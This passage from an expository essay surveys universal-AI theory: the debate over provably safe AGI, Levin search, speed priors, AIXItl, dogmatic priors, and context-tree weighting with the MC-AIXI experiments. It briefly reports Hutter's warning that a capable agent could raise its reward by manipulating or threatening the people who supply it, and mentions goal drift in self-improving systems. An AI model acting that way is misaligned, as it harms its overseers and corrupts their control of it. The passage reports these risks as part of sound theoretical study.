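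The predictor looks at least as troublesome. GOLEM accepts a predictor that would have done well on past data, then relies on it to forecast what a more capable program will do. Good performance on past data is weak evidence of accuracy in rare situations, and a self-improving AI would keep producing unprecedented situations. The architecture could remain intact, as the conjecture requires, while the AI chose its programs using bad forecasts.

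### What would have settled the matter

Loosemore said he would change his mind if he saw a complete Bayesian system that forms new and increasingly abstract concepts in fields far from its original programming, through contact with a rich environment, without any mechanism liable to make it complex. He asked people to stop sending him proofs about the Bayesian core. Passing his test would require building and running an AGI, which the institute wanted to avoid until it had its proof. Passing also would not show that the system was safe, since a system could form excellent concepts while its goals drifted.

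Yudkowsky set the other side a more modest test. He asked for one technical insight from the study of chaos that gives better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes, and said that a good enough case would put the subject at the top of his reading list. Loosemore protested that chaos theory is a different field from Complex Systems, and that demanding a predictive equation missed an argument about the limits of such equations. Two weeks later, Wilson wrote that nobody had yet produced a real example of complexity theory being useful. The demand was a reasonable way to decide what to study, but it was less reasonable as a test of Loosemore's claim, because a field can be poor at predicting systems and still be right that they are hard to predict.

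Yudkowsky thought that no one should build an AGI without knowing it was safe. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had come to think his own early plans would have ended in disaster, and that he should have refused to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which discussed the renamed institute's plans, he said that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an arbitrary AGI project on the brink of success, and that the project would need to have worked with that level of concern from the start.

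In remarks that appear in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Goertzel said that he was unconvinced that provably safe AGI was even feasible, and that researchers should study the ethics of early AGI systems empirically, as in any other science. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, he hoped for an AGI that would be predictably beneficial in a statistical sense, given what people knew about the system and the world at the time. Researchers can collect experimental evidence without first solving any deep problem, but it comes from systems weak enough to study safely, and Goertzel conceded that prototypes would give limited direct information about superhuman systems.

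Wilson's condition was a tractable design that met the structural requirements. Meeting it would have provided an assurance before anyone ran a powerful AI. The design required a form of Bayesian reasoning that could run on a real machine and was clean enough to prove things about. In September 2005 Wilson was, as far as he knew, the only person working on this. If people tried really hard to find such a design and failed, he would fall back on probabilistic methods, but he didn't say how anyone would know when to do so.

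## Searching programs under a time limit: Levin search and AIXItl

Wilson was looking for a design that had proven guarantees and that a real machine could run. Two constructions from the theory of universal induction come close. Levin search solves any solvable problem whose answers are easy to check, and AIXItl is a version of AIXI with fixed limits on program length and running time. Both have theorems about how they perform, and a computer could run either one, but they take too many steps to be practical.

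### Levin search

A computer that runs programs one at a time, shortest first, gets stuck on the first one that never stops. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search that avoids this by running all programs side by side. An n-bit program gets a 2^−n share of the total running time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. The shares add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of a longer one.

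*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a simple way to divide the time among programs. In phase $i$, the search runs every program of length $\ell$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. In phase 5, a 3-bit program runs for four steps and a 5-bit program for one. In phase 6, both run for twice as long, and 6-bit programs run for one step. The search checks every output and stops when one solves the problem.

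A solution that is $\ell$ bits long and needs $t$ steps will have had its $t$ steps once the whole search has used about $2^{\ell}\times t$. For a solution of 20 bits that runs for 1,000 steps, this comes to about a billion steps, or a millisecond on a machine that does 10¹² steps a second. For a solution of 60 bits with the same running time it comes to about 10²¹ steps, which would take the same machine some 36 years. (Starting every program afresh in each phase can raise these figures by a factor of up to four.)

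Levin search is slower than the fastest program for a problem by a factor that depends on that program's length, not on the size of the problem. When the task is factoring numbers, for example, the slowdown stays the same as the numbers get larger. No method beats Levin search if constant factors are ignored, as they often are in computer science. But the slowdown is about 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, so for a one-kilobyte program, which has 8,000 bits, it is a number with more than 2,400 digits.

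The programming language matters more than the hardware here. A computer twice as fast can search programs only one bit longer in the same time. A new command that does in 5 bits what used to take 45 would cut the 36 years to a millisecond, but only on problems where that command is useful. Giving it a short code also leaves fewer short codes for other commands.

### The Speed Prior

Levin search needs a way to check answers. A forecaster has none, because the data it is forecasting have not arrived, so it has to weigh up all the programs that fit the data so far. Solomonoff's prior does this by length alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative also penalises running time. Filan and colleagues study a close variant that is easier to read:

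$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ that prints the data $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. So all the strings that no program can print within a million steps together get at most a millionth of the probability. Schmidhuber's own prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that its numerator is $2^{-2\ell(p)}$, so it counts length twice.

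The difference can change which program is preferred. Suppose two programs fit the data, one that is 10 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), and another that is 25 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of short, slow program | Weight of longer, fast program | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | slow, 32,768 to 1 |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | fast, 32 to 1 |
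| Schmidhuber | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | slow, 1,024 to 1 |

Whether explanations that take longer to compute should get less weight depends on the world. An account of the Speed Prior published by Serious Science describes it as a reasonable way to turn limits on resources into prior probabilities. It applies the prior to the whole history of the universe, as if a program chosen according to that prior had computed it. But some ordinary processes take a lot of computation. Hutter's examples are the chemistry of biological molecules and a skilled opponent in a game of strategy.

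Dominance still holds with a speed penalty, but in a weaker form. The guaranteed fraction shrinks as the data get longer, because printing more data takes more steps. If the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length (polynomial time), the extra log loss grows only with the logarithm of that length.

This makes little difference to a forecaster that always names the more probable digit. If a 100-bit program prints a sequence, using $n^2$ steps for the first $n$ digits, Filan and colleagues' bound limits their variant to 194 errors in the first million digits and 222 in the first billion. The same reasoning limits Solomonoff's predictor to 139 errors, however long the sequence is.

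For data with some randomness, Filan and colleagues compare the predictor with one that knows the true process $\mu$. Each prediction costs between 0 and 1, $L_\mu$ is the expected total cost to the informed predictor over $n$ digits, and $L_S$ is the cost to theirs. If some program can estimate the probabilities that $\mu$ gives, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, then

$$L_S-L_\mu\;\le\;2D_n+2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}$$

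where $D_n$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. If $D_n$ were 100 and the informed predictor made 100,000 errors in a million digits, the other would make at most about 6,500 more. The proof fails for Schmidhuber's original prior, because counting length twice squares the probability that the bound gives to the data. On fair coin tosses this allows an extra bit of loss for every toss, so the bound says nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that the result itself is false for that prior.

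Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, but the known methods are very slow. For an arbitrary string of $n$ digits, the time to approximate Schmidhuber's prior grows exponentially with $n$, and for the variant it grows doubly exponentially. No polynomial-time method is possible. If a polynomial-time program could approximate the prior closely, another program could use it to build a sequence by always printing the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. That sequence would take polynomial time to compute, so by the loss bound the predictor should make few errors on it. But the predictor gets every digit wrong, which is a contradiction.

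By the same argument, any predictor that succeeds on everything within a given time limit must itself exceed that limit. The alternative is to fix the limit in advance, as Vladimir Vovk did in 1989 with a predictor that runs in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues point out that this predictor can miss any process that needs slightly more time than the user allowed for. Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time to approximate when the data come from a polynomial-time program, and those are also the data on which it has a proven loss bound.

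### How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter published AIXItl, a time-limited agent, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) and described it more fully in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). The agent considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per action.

AIXItl limits AIXI's computation by searching through complete agent programs instead of environments. An agent program can use any shortcut its code contains, and it can store information from one step to the next. Hutter rejects the more obvious approach, which keeps AIXI's formula but mixes over only those environments that are short and fast to simulate. That approach takes about $2^l$ times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single known environment. Brute-force planning is useless even without the extra factor, since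 a chess program that works that way in reasonable time plays very badly.

The ideal way to rank these programs would be by expected future reward under AIXI's mixture, but nobody can compute that. Hutter instead has each program output a number along with each action, as its claim about the reward it will collect from then on. A program could simply claim an enormous reward, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves. Write $w_k^p$ for the claim of program $p$ at step $k$ and $V_k^p$ for its expected future reward under the mixture. The proof has to establish that

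$$w_k^p\;\le\;V_k^p\quad\text{at every step and after every history}$$

This can be proved even though $V_k^p$ cannot be computed, because a program can approach $V_k^p$ from below, as with Solomonoff's prior, and report the subtotal it has reached so far. Given enough time, such subtotals come arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

The full procedure has five steps, of which AIXItl carries out the first two only once, before it acts.

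1. It generates every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. It runs each remaining program for up to $t$ steps, and sets the claim to zero if the program has not answered by then.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. It receives an observation and a reward and goes back to step 3.

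### Which rivals it matches

Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with any other program that is at most $l$ bits long, takes at most $t$ steps per action, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it never overestimates its own expected reward. After every possible history, AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as high as the other program's.

The theorem compares the rewards that programs can justify claiming, which can differ from the rewards they would collect. Suppose one program would collect 90 but can justify a claim of only 40, while another would collect 50 and can justify a claim of 45. AIXItl follows the second and collects 40 points less than it would have with the first, without violating the theorem. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their outputs. A program may choose good actions but take too long to justify them, or it may never overstate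 its expected reward but have no short enough proof of this.

AIXItl also picks a new winner at every step. Hutter notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started, which is hard in the middle of a chess game and easier between games. The condition on claims also doesn't require a program to maintain its claim from one step to the next. A program could win the first step with a justified claim of 100, claim zero at the second, and be replaced by a program that doesn't use the rest of its plan.

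AIXItl finishes all its proofs before its first action, as the Singularity Institute wanted from a verified AI. But they show only that a program doesn't claim more reward than the mixture expects it to get. They don't limit how the agent gets its reward, and Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent could increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it.

### The size of the constants

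AIXItl's computation time per action is proportional to $2^l\times t$. If $l$ is 100 bits and $t$ is a million steps, one action takes about 10³⁶ steps, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ years at 10¹² steps a second. The search for proofs takes time proportional to $l_P^2\times2^{l_P}$, and $l_P$ must be much larger than $l$ because a proof about a program must contain a description of it. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

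People on an early mailing list about AGI disagreed over how much this matters. Hutter's website keeps some of the posts, without names or dates, in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One writer found the work more exciting in theory than in practice, since the "constant factor" is the computation needed to try every other program before reaching the best one. Another replied that the problem "isn't as bad as it seems". He thought the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AGI on silicon, but gave no figure.

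At 10¹² steps a second and a million steps per program, a machine that spent a century on each action could search programs up to $l = 51$ bits long. A million such machines would add 20 bits, so plain AIXItl would be feasible only if a human-level agent fitted into about 70 bits, or nine characters. His estimate makes sense only if he had in mind a much cleverer search, which would no longer be AIXItl.

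Hutter acknowledged these limits. He thought a direct implementation possible at best for toy environments, and expected that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing universality would be very difficult. Another of his constructions removes this factor, but requires an even larger fixed amount of computation at the start. The theorem guarantees that AIXItl will eventually match any qualifying rival, but for every rival worth matching, this would take much longer than the user's lifetime, so the guarantee has no practical use.

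The demand for proof may also keep AIXItl from learning from experience. A forum post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game in which the player sees a 512-bit string and presses a button marked 0 or 1. Pressing 1 always wins a dollar. The player then sees a shorter string that produces the first one when put through a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. After a few rounds, a person would ignore the strings and press 1. But AIXItl can't prove that the current string, like all the earlier ones, is the hash of a shorter string. The author argues that it must therefore treat the current round as unlike every previous round. If its prior favours the idea that this round also rewards 0, no amount of past experience will correct it.

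A commenter objected that the strings don't affect the reward, so AIXItl could treat them as noise. The author replied that failing to prove the string genuine affects AIXItl in the same way as learning that it is fake. Neither proved their claim. The commenter is probably right for most programming languages, because a rule that reverses the reward in the current round takes extra bits to write. The author's argument works only in a language where that rule is the shorter one.

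### A badly chosen universal computer

The choice of language matters little for prediction. Changing the universal computer changes description lengths by at most a constant, so the number of errors also changes by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. It is built from any computable policy, such as "do nothing", by adding one environment to the mixture. That environment matches the predictions of the rest of the mixture for as long as the agent follows the policy, but after the first deviation it gives zero reward forever, a state they call hell. Following the policy therefore never produces evidence against the added environment.

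Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the environment with the hell in it has about 91% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has the other 9%. The expected value of disobedience is then at most 0.09, even if disobedience leads to perfect reward whenever the hell isn't real. So the agent obeys for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obedience, however much better the alternatives are. If the task is to predict binary digits and the dogma is a policy that gets one in three right, AIXI will also get one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

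The prior in this example is close to a normal one by the usual measure, even though it looks rigged, because the dogmatic computer needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. A pure predictor that used the dogmatic mixture would lose little more than 4 bits in total. But the same small difference can permanently ruin an agent because, as in Legg's room of buttons, an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

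AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own behaviour, so its forecasts can be excellent even when its actions are terrible. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. They also show that AIXI's claim to the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the choice of universal computer. This measure is expected reward averaged over all computable environments by their Occam weights. With the wrong universal computer, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, and with some universal computers, "do nothing" scores close to the maximum.

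AIXItl has the same problem because it measures claims against the same mixture. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that keeps AIXItl from taking any action.

### Replies

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the computers in their examples are unnatural, and their theorems do not show that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogma. But we still lack a definition of "natural" that rules out the bad cases. One could require that the chosen computer and some reference computer can each imitate the other with a short program, but then someone has to choose the reference. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by averaging over all universal computers according to how easily they imitate one another, and found that no such average exists.

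A more practical reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior weight and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example above, about one pick in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture, and one harmless act of disobedience would refute the dogma. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever universal computer it uses.

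But the optimum here means the best still possible given what the agent has already done. An agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard if it does as well as it can there. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration corrects a dogmatic prior when mistakes are reversible. When some mistakes are irreversible, the agent would have to know which ones to avoid, and that knowledge can come only from its prior.

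One can also shrink the hypothesis class. In some classes where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead comes to act optimally. Shrinking the class gives up universality, and it helps only if the agent can also always recover from its mistakes in the real world.

Bennett (2025) argues in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that it is pointless to rate software apart from the hardware that interprets it and the world it acts in, because the choice of universal computer can make any software agent optimal. He would measure all three together, by the range of tasks the whole system completes. This avoids relying on an arbitrary universal computer, but it gives up the single standard for all agents that made AIXI attractive to theorists.

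### Computable versions since 2025

Recent work has done more to clarify AIXItl's limitations than to speed it up. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies when the value of a policy can be approximated from below, as AIXItl's claims require. Such approximations can help prove that AIXItl approaches AIXI as its time and length limits grow, but the result depends on the strength of the proof system, for which the paper refers to Leike's section on the Gödel prior. Convergence of this kind does not establish how large those limits must be for AIXItl to come close to AIXI.

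Self-AIXI reduces a different part of the computation. Its agent keeps a mixture over policies, updates it according to how well each policy predicts the agent's own actions, and gradually improves its estimates of each action's value. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes this as a way to approximate AIXI without exhaustive search over future actions. However, Self-AIXI still uses the universal mixture, which any practical implementation has to approximate. The paper also states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has any prior weight. This is not true in general, because AIXI can fail under the dogmatic prior even though that prior gives every computable environment some weight.

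*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the existing algorithms impractical but takes them as a sign that universal intelligence is a matter of degree and improves, in principle, with more computing power and data. For plain AIXItl the improvement would be very slow, since doubling the computing power adds only one bit to $l$. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls practical approximations a key area of interest. The work it cites for them is a 2011 agent that replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over a much smaller class.

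## Exact averaging over a small class: context trees and MC-AIXI

AIXItl considers every program up to some length and needs far more time than anyone has. The 2011 agent, MC-AIXI, excludes almost all programs so that an ordinary computer can calculate its Bayesian mixture exactly. Its hypotheses are context trees, which predict the next binary digit from the last few.

The method for averaging over these trees comes from *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995), a paper on data compression. Good compression requires good prediction. If a predictor's total log loss on a file is 100 bits, a standard coding technique can use the predictor to store the file in at most 102 bits.

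### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator

Suppose a machine prints digits independently, with some fixed but unknown chance of a 1. After $a$ 0s and $b$ 1s, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives the next digit this probability of being a 1:

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The estimated probability that the next digit is 1 starts at one half and falls to one quarter after a single 0. A run of four 0s gets a probability of ½ × ¾ × ⅚ × ⅞, or about 0.273. The formula is an exact Bayesian mixture over every possible chance between 0 and 1, under a prior that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. On any sequence of $n$ digits, the estimator's log loss is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits above that of the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight, which is about 11 bits for a million digits.

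A context tree uses one such estimator for each context it distinguishes. A tree with no branches has a single estimator for all digits, whatever came before them. A tree that branches once has two leaves, with one estimator for digits that follow a 0 and another for digits that follow a 1. Further branching makes the context depend on earlier digits as well.

Take the sequence 01010101, preceded by a 1 so that the first digit also has a context.

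| Model | Counts | Probability of 01010101 | Posterior with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | four 0s and four 1s | 0.0011 | 1.4% |
| One bit of memory | after a 1, four 0s; after a 0, four 1s | 0.273 × 0.273 = 0.0748 | 98.6% |

The evidence favours the model with memory by 70 to 1. That model assigns probability 0.9 to the next digit being 0, while the memoryless model assigns 0.5, so the mixture assigns about 0.894.

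### Averaging over every tree at once

There are 677 trees with a depth of at most four, and each further level roughly squares the number. At depth 20 the number of trees has more than 185,000 digits. Context-tree weighting avoids listing them. At each node $s$, which stands for a context, it keeps the counts of 0s and 1s that have followed that context. It then works from the deepest nodes up to the root:

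$$P_w^s=\begin{cases}P_{kt}^s & \text{if } s \text{ is at the maximum depth}\\[4pt]\tfrac12P_{kt}^s+\tfrac12\,P_w^{0s}\,P_w^{1s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$P_{kt}^s$ is the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives to all the digits seen in context $s$. The first term of the sum covers trees that stop at $s$ and treat those digits alike, and the second covers trees that split $s$ into the two longer contexts $0s$ and $1s$. Each factor in the product is a weighted sum over all the trees that could grow from that branch, so multiplying the two covers every combination of a left tree and a right tree. The value at the root is the exact mixture over all trees.

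A new digit affects only the nodes on one path from the root, so a tree of depth $D$ needs $D+1$ updates per digit. At depth 20, the average covers more than $2^{2^{19}}$ trees but needs only 21 updates per digit.

The halves in the formula also define an Occam prior. Describing a tree takes one bit for each decision to stop or split above the maximum depth, and each bit halves the tree's prior weight. If the maximum depth is at least two, the memoryless tree takes one decision and gets a weight of 1/2, while the tree with one bit of memory takes three (split, stop, stop) and gets 1/8. In the example, this 4:1 prior ratio against memory would reduce the odds in its favor from 70:1 to 17.5:1.

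Willems and colleagues prove a loss bound that holds for every sequence and every length. For a tree $S$ with $|S|$ leaves, let $\Gamma(S)$ be its description length in bits and $L_S$ its log loss with the best fixed probabilities at its leaves. The loss $L$ of the mixture on $n$ digits then satisfies

$$L\;\le\;L_S+\Gamma(S)+|S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{|S|}+1\right)\qquad (n\ge|S|)$$

In the two-model example, the tree with memory could have predicted every digit perfectly, so its loss is zero. The bound allows the mixture 1 bit of loss for the tree and 4 bits for its two probabilities. The mixture's actual loss is 4.72 bits, close to the limit of 5.

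The term $\Gamma(S)$ comes from dominance. The last term accounts for having to learn the probabilities, and it grows by half a bit per leaf each time the data doubles. After a million digits, the total allowance is about 24 bits for a tree with two leaves, but it can be very large for a tree with a million leaves.

### How MC-AIXI uses the trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) turns this predictor into an agent. The agent's history is one long string of bits encoding its actions, observations and rewards. It predicts only the observation and reward bits, since it chooses the actions itself. Each bit position in an observation or reward has its own context tree, so the third bit of a reward, for instance, doesn't share statistics with the first bit of an observation. The product of the separate mixtures is an exact mixture over all combinations of trees.

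Planning with this model is harder. In their largest test, a version of the arcade game Pacman, an action takes 2 bits, an observation 16 and a reward 8. Checking every possible future just four steps ahead would mean about 2 × 10³¹ cases. MC-AIXI instead draws possible futures at random from its own predictions, using a procedure called ρUCT. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the present, it follows the tree of futures explored so far, choosing actions that look good or that it has rarely tried.
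2. When it reaches the edge of that tree, it adds a new node.
3. It continues with random actions until it reaches the planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead.
4. It adds the total reward to the running averages along the path.

In the first stage it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward found so far for action $a$ after history $h$, and the denominator scales it by the remaining horizon $m$ and the range of possible rewards. $T$ counts visits, so the second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the weight of that term. The agent also updates the context trees during each simulated future and reverses those updates afterwards. It can therefore plan to gather information, if the information increases its reward within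 the horizon.

### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In Tiger, the agent can open one of two doors. It gains 10 points if it finds gold behind the door and loses 100 if it finds a tiger. It can also listen first, which loses one point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent must stand up before opening a door, but listening is only useful while it is seated. Kuhn poker is a poker game with three cards.

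They let the agent learn while often acting at random, then switched off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles, each with one action and one response. The last column below gives the results when ρUCT is replaced with a simpler planner that compares first actions and plays randomly after that.

| Problem | Training cycles | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
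|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
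| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or nearly so. The score in rock-paper-scissors is easy to check. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper for a certain win. This strategy earns 0.25 per round on average. The agent's score matches this, so it apparently learned to use a loss to set up a certain win.

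The agent also matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. The lack of public reference code for U-Tree weakens this comparison a little, because Veness and colleagues had to write their own version.

Less impressively, the agent needed half a million cycles of training to play noughts and crosses well against an opponent who moved at random, and five million for a game with three cards. The simpler planner did about as well on most of the problems, which Veness and colleagues attribute to the modest set of tests.

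In Pacman the agent couldn't see the layout of the maze and could sense walls, food and ghosts only at short range. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and flee from ghosts, and it was still improving with more experience. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but this may not have lowered its score much, since the listed rewards include nothing for catching one. It also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, probably because nothing within its four-step horizon made one direction look better than the other.

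### What planning by sampling adds to the error

MC-AIXI computes the average over trees exactly but only approximates the best action, using ρUCT. As the number of simulations grows without limit, ρUCT's estimates converge on the values that exhaustive planning with the same model would give. With a limited number, it can miss outcomes that are rare and very bad.

In Tiger, for example, after two matching sounds there is about a 97% chance that the tiger is behind the door they came from. A planner that simulated opening the other door 20 times would see no tiger in 54% of cases, and would then value opening it at the full 10 points, when the true expected value is about 6.7. Opening the door would still be the right decision here, but if the penalty for meeting the tiger were larger, the same error could lead to a disastrous choice. More simulations reduce this error, which helps to explain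 why the two Tiger problems needed 25,000 simulations per action.

The search can also take a very long time to settle on the best plan. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) studies UCT, the method that ρUCT extends, on a problem where the best reward lies at the end of a long branch and every way off that branch looks better at first. For a branch of depth $D$, the loss before UCT settles on it grows like a tower of $D-1$ exponentials. If we ignore constants, the loss is about 4 million for a depth of 4 and a number with more than a million digits for a depth of 5. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) studies the same worst case for the search used in AlphaGo.

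Most problems are not constructed to make the search fail. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such results don't explain why UCT works so well in Go with a limited number of simulations. But UCT's success in Go doesn't show that a new problem contains no such trap.

Limited computing also undermines MC-AIXI's exploration. An ideal Bayesian agent explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward over its whole life, but MC-AIXI can only look a few steps ahead. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random during training, with a probability that fell over time. After 10,000 cycles in Tiger, it was still choosing at random 36% of the time. This is harmless in a simulation, where the agent can open the tiger's door thousands of times.

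### What holds inside the class

The agent's guarantees require that some combination of context trees within the depth limit describes the environment. Veness and colleagues compare the reward the model predicts for a policy over the next $H$ steps with the reward the policy would actually earn. The squared difference, summed over the agent's lifetime, is at most $2H^3r^2B$, where $r$ is the largest single-step reward. The term $B$ accounts for learning the trees and their probabilities, and grows with the logarithm of the agent's lifetime.

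With a horizon of 5, rewards of at most 1 and a $B$ of 100, the sum is at most 25,000. On a total reward of up to 5, this allows a typical error of 0.16 over a million cycles and 1.6 over 10,000 cycles. The bound covers only the policy that the agent follows, so it doesn't ensure that the agent judges untried policies correctly.

Some Bayesian agents come to act optimally in environments where mistakes are always reversible. Veness and colleagues also extend this result to MC-AIXI, but admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The original theorem assumes exact planning and a countable set of models, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator averages over a continuum.

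### Simple patterns that the trees miss

Many patterns with very short programs have no small context tree, so Rathmanner and Hutter are generous when they call context-tree weighting an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction.

Suppose each binary digit copies the one 21 places earlier with a probability of 90%, starting from 21 random digits. A context tree of depth 20 predicts from only the previous 20 digits, which carry no information about the next one. It therefore loses about 1 bit per digit no matter how much data it gets, compared with 0.47 bits for a predictor that knows the rule.

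Raising the maximum depth to 21 brings the rule into the class. A programmer could write the rule in one line, but a context tree needs about two million leaves to represent it. The tree can't skip digits, so to use the 21st it has to branch on the 20 in between. Each leaf has to learn the same 90% rule separately, and the loss bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over coin tossing until about 13 million digits have gone by.

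Some patterns lie outside the class at every depth. One example comes from tossing a coin repeatedly and writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. The 1s always come in runs of even length, so predicting the next digit requires knowing whether the current run has an odd or even number of 1s so far, and a run can be longer than any fixed depth. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) treats this pattern, called the Even Process, as a standard example of infinite memory. Still, the previous 20 digits are enough to determine this for all but about one digit in a thousand, so being outside the class hardly matters here for a tree of depth 20, though it can matter a lot for other patterns.

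In Pacman, MC-AIXI predicts from the last 96 bits of its history, but each step takes up 26 bits, so its memory covers fewer than four steps. A ghost last seen five moves ago can't affect its predictions. Veness and colleagues say the agent would do poorly wherever no tree of limited depth predicts well. They also say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound, which neural networks now handle routinely.

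A user can sometimes detect this kind of misspecification from the data. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, the convergence theorem implies that no tree in the class is a good model. In *Inferring Markov Chains*, Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler compare models with different memory lengths as the amount of data grows, and use changes in the results to infer the structure of processes outside the class. Both approaches need data from the process itself, so they come too late for a first attempt at a dangerous task.

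### Successors

Some later work enlarged the class and kept the averaging exact. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) changed the recursion so that the preferred tree can change during a sequence. The new method's running time grows at the same rate as the original's, and it consistently compressed a standard collection of files better.

In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) questioned whether the averaging was necessary. Their agent searches for one good context tree and uses only that tree. It was competitive with MC-AIXI while using less time and memory, so good results on problems this small are weak evidence for the Bayesian mixture. The mixture's advantage is its loss bound, which holds for every sequence, whereas a search may settle on the wrong tree.

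Statisticians still use context trees. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) defines a family of priors by weighting the nodes, and the software package *bacontrees* (2026) recovers the original method exactly as a special case. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses trees of depth 20 to evaluate machine-written text. Trees of that depth cover at most two and a half characters of ordinary English, which is enough to capture spelling habits but not meaning.

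Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) make the largest change to the agent itself in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Their trees branch on logical statements about the whole history instead of on the most recent bits. In the copying example, a tree that branched on the statement "the digit 21 places back was a 1" would need two leaves instead of two million. Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, still computes an exact mixture, and they tested it on controlling epidemics in large contact networks.

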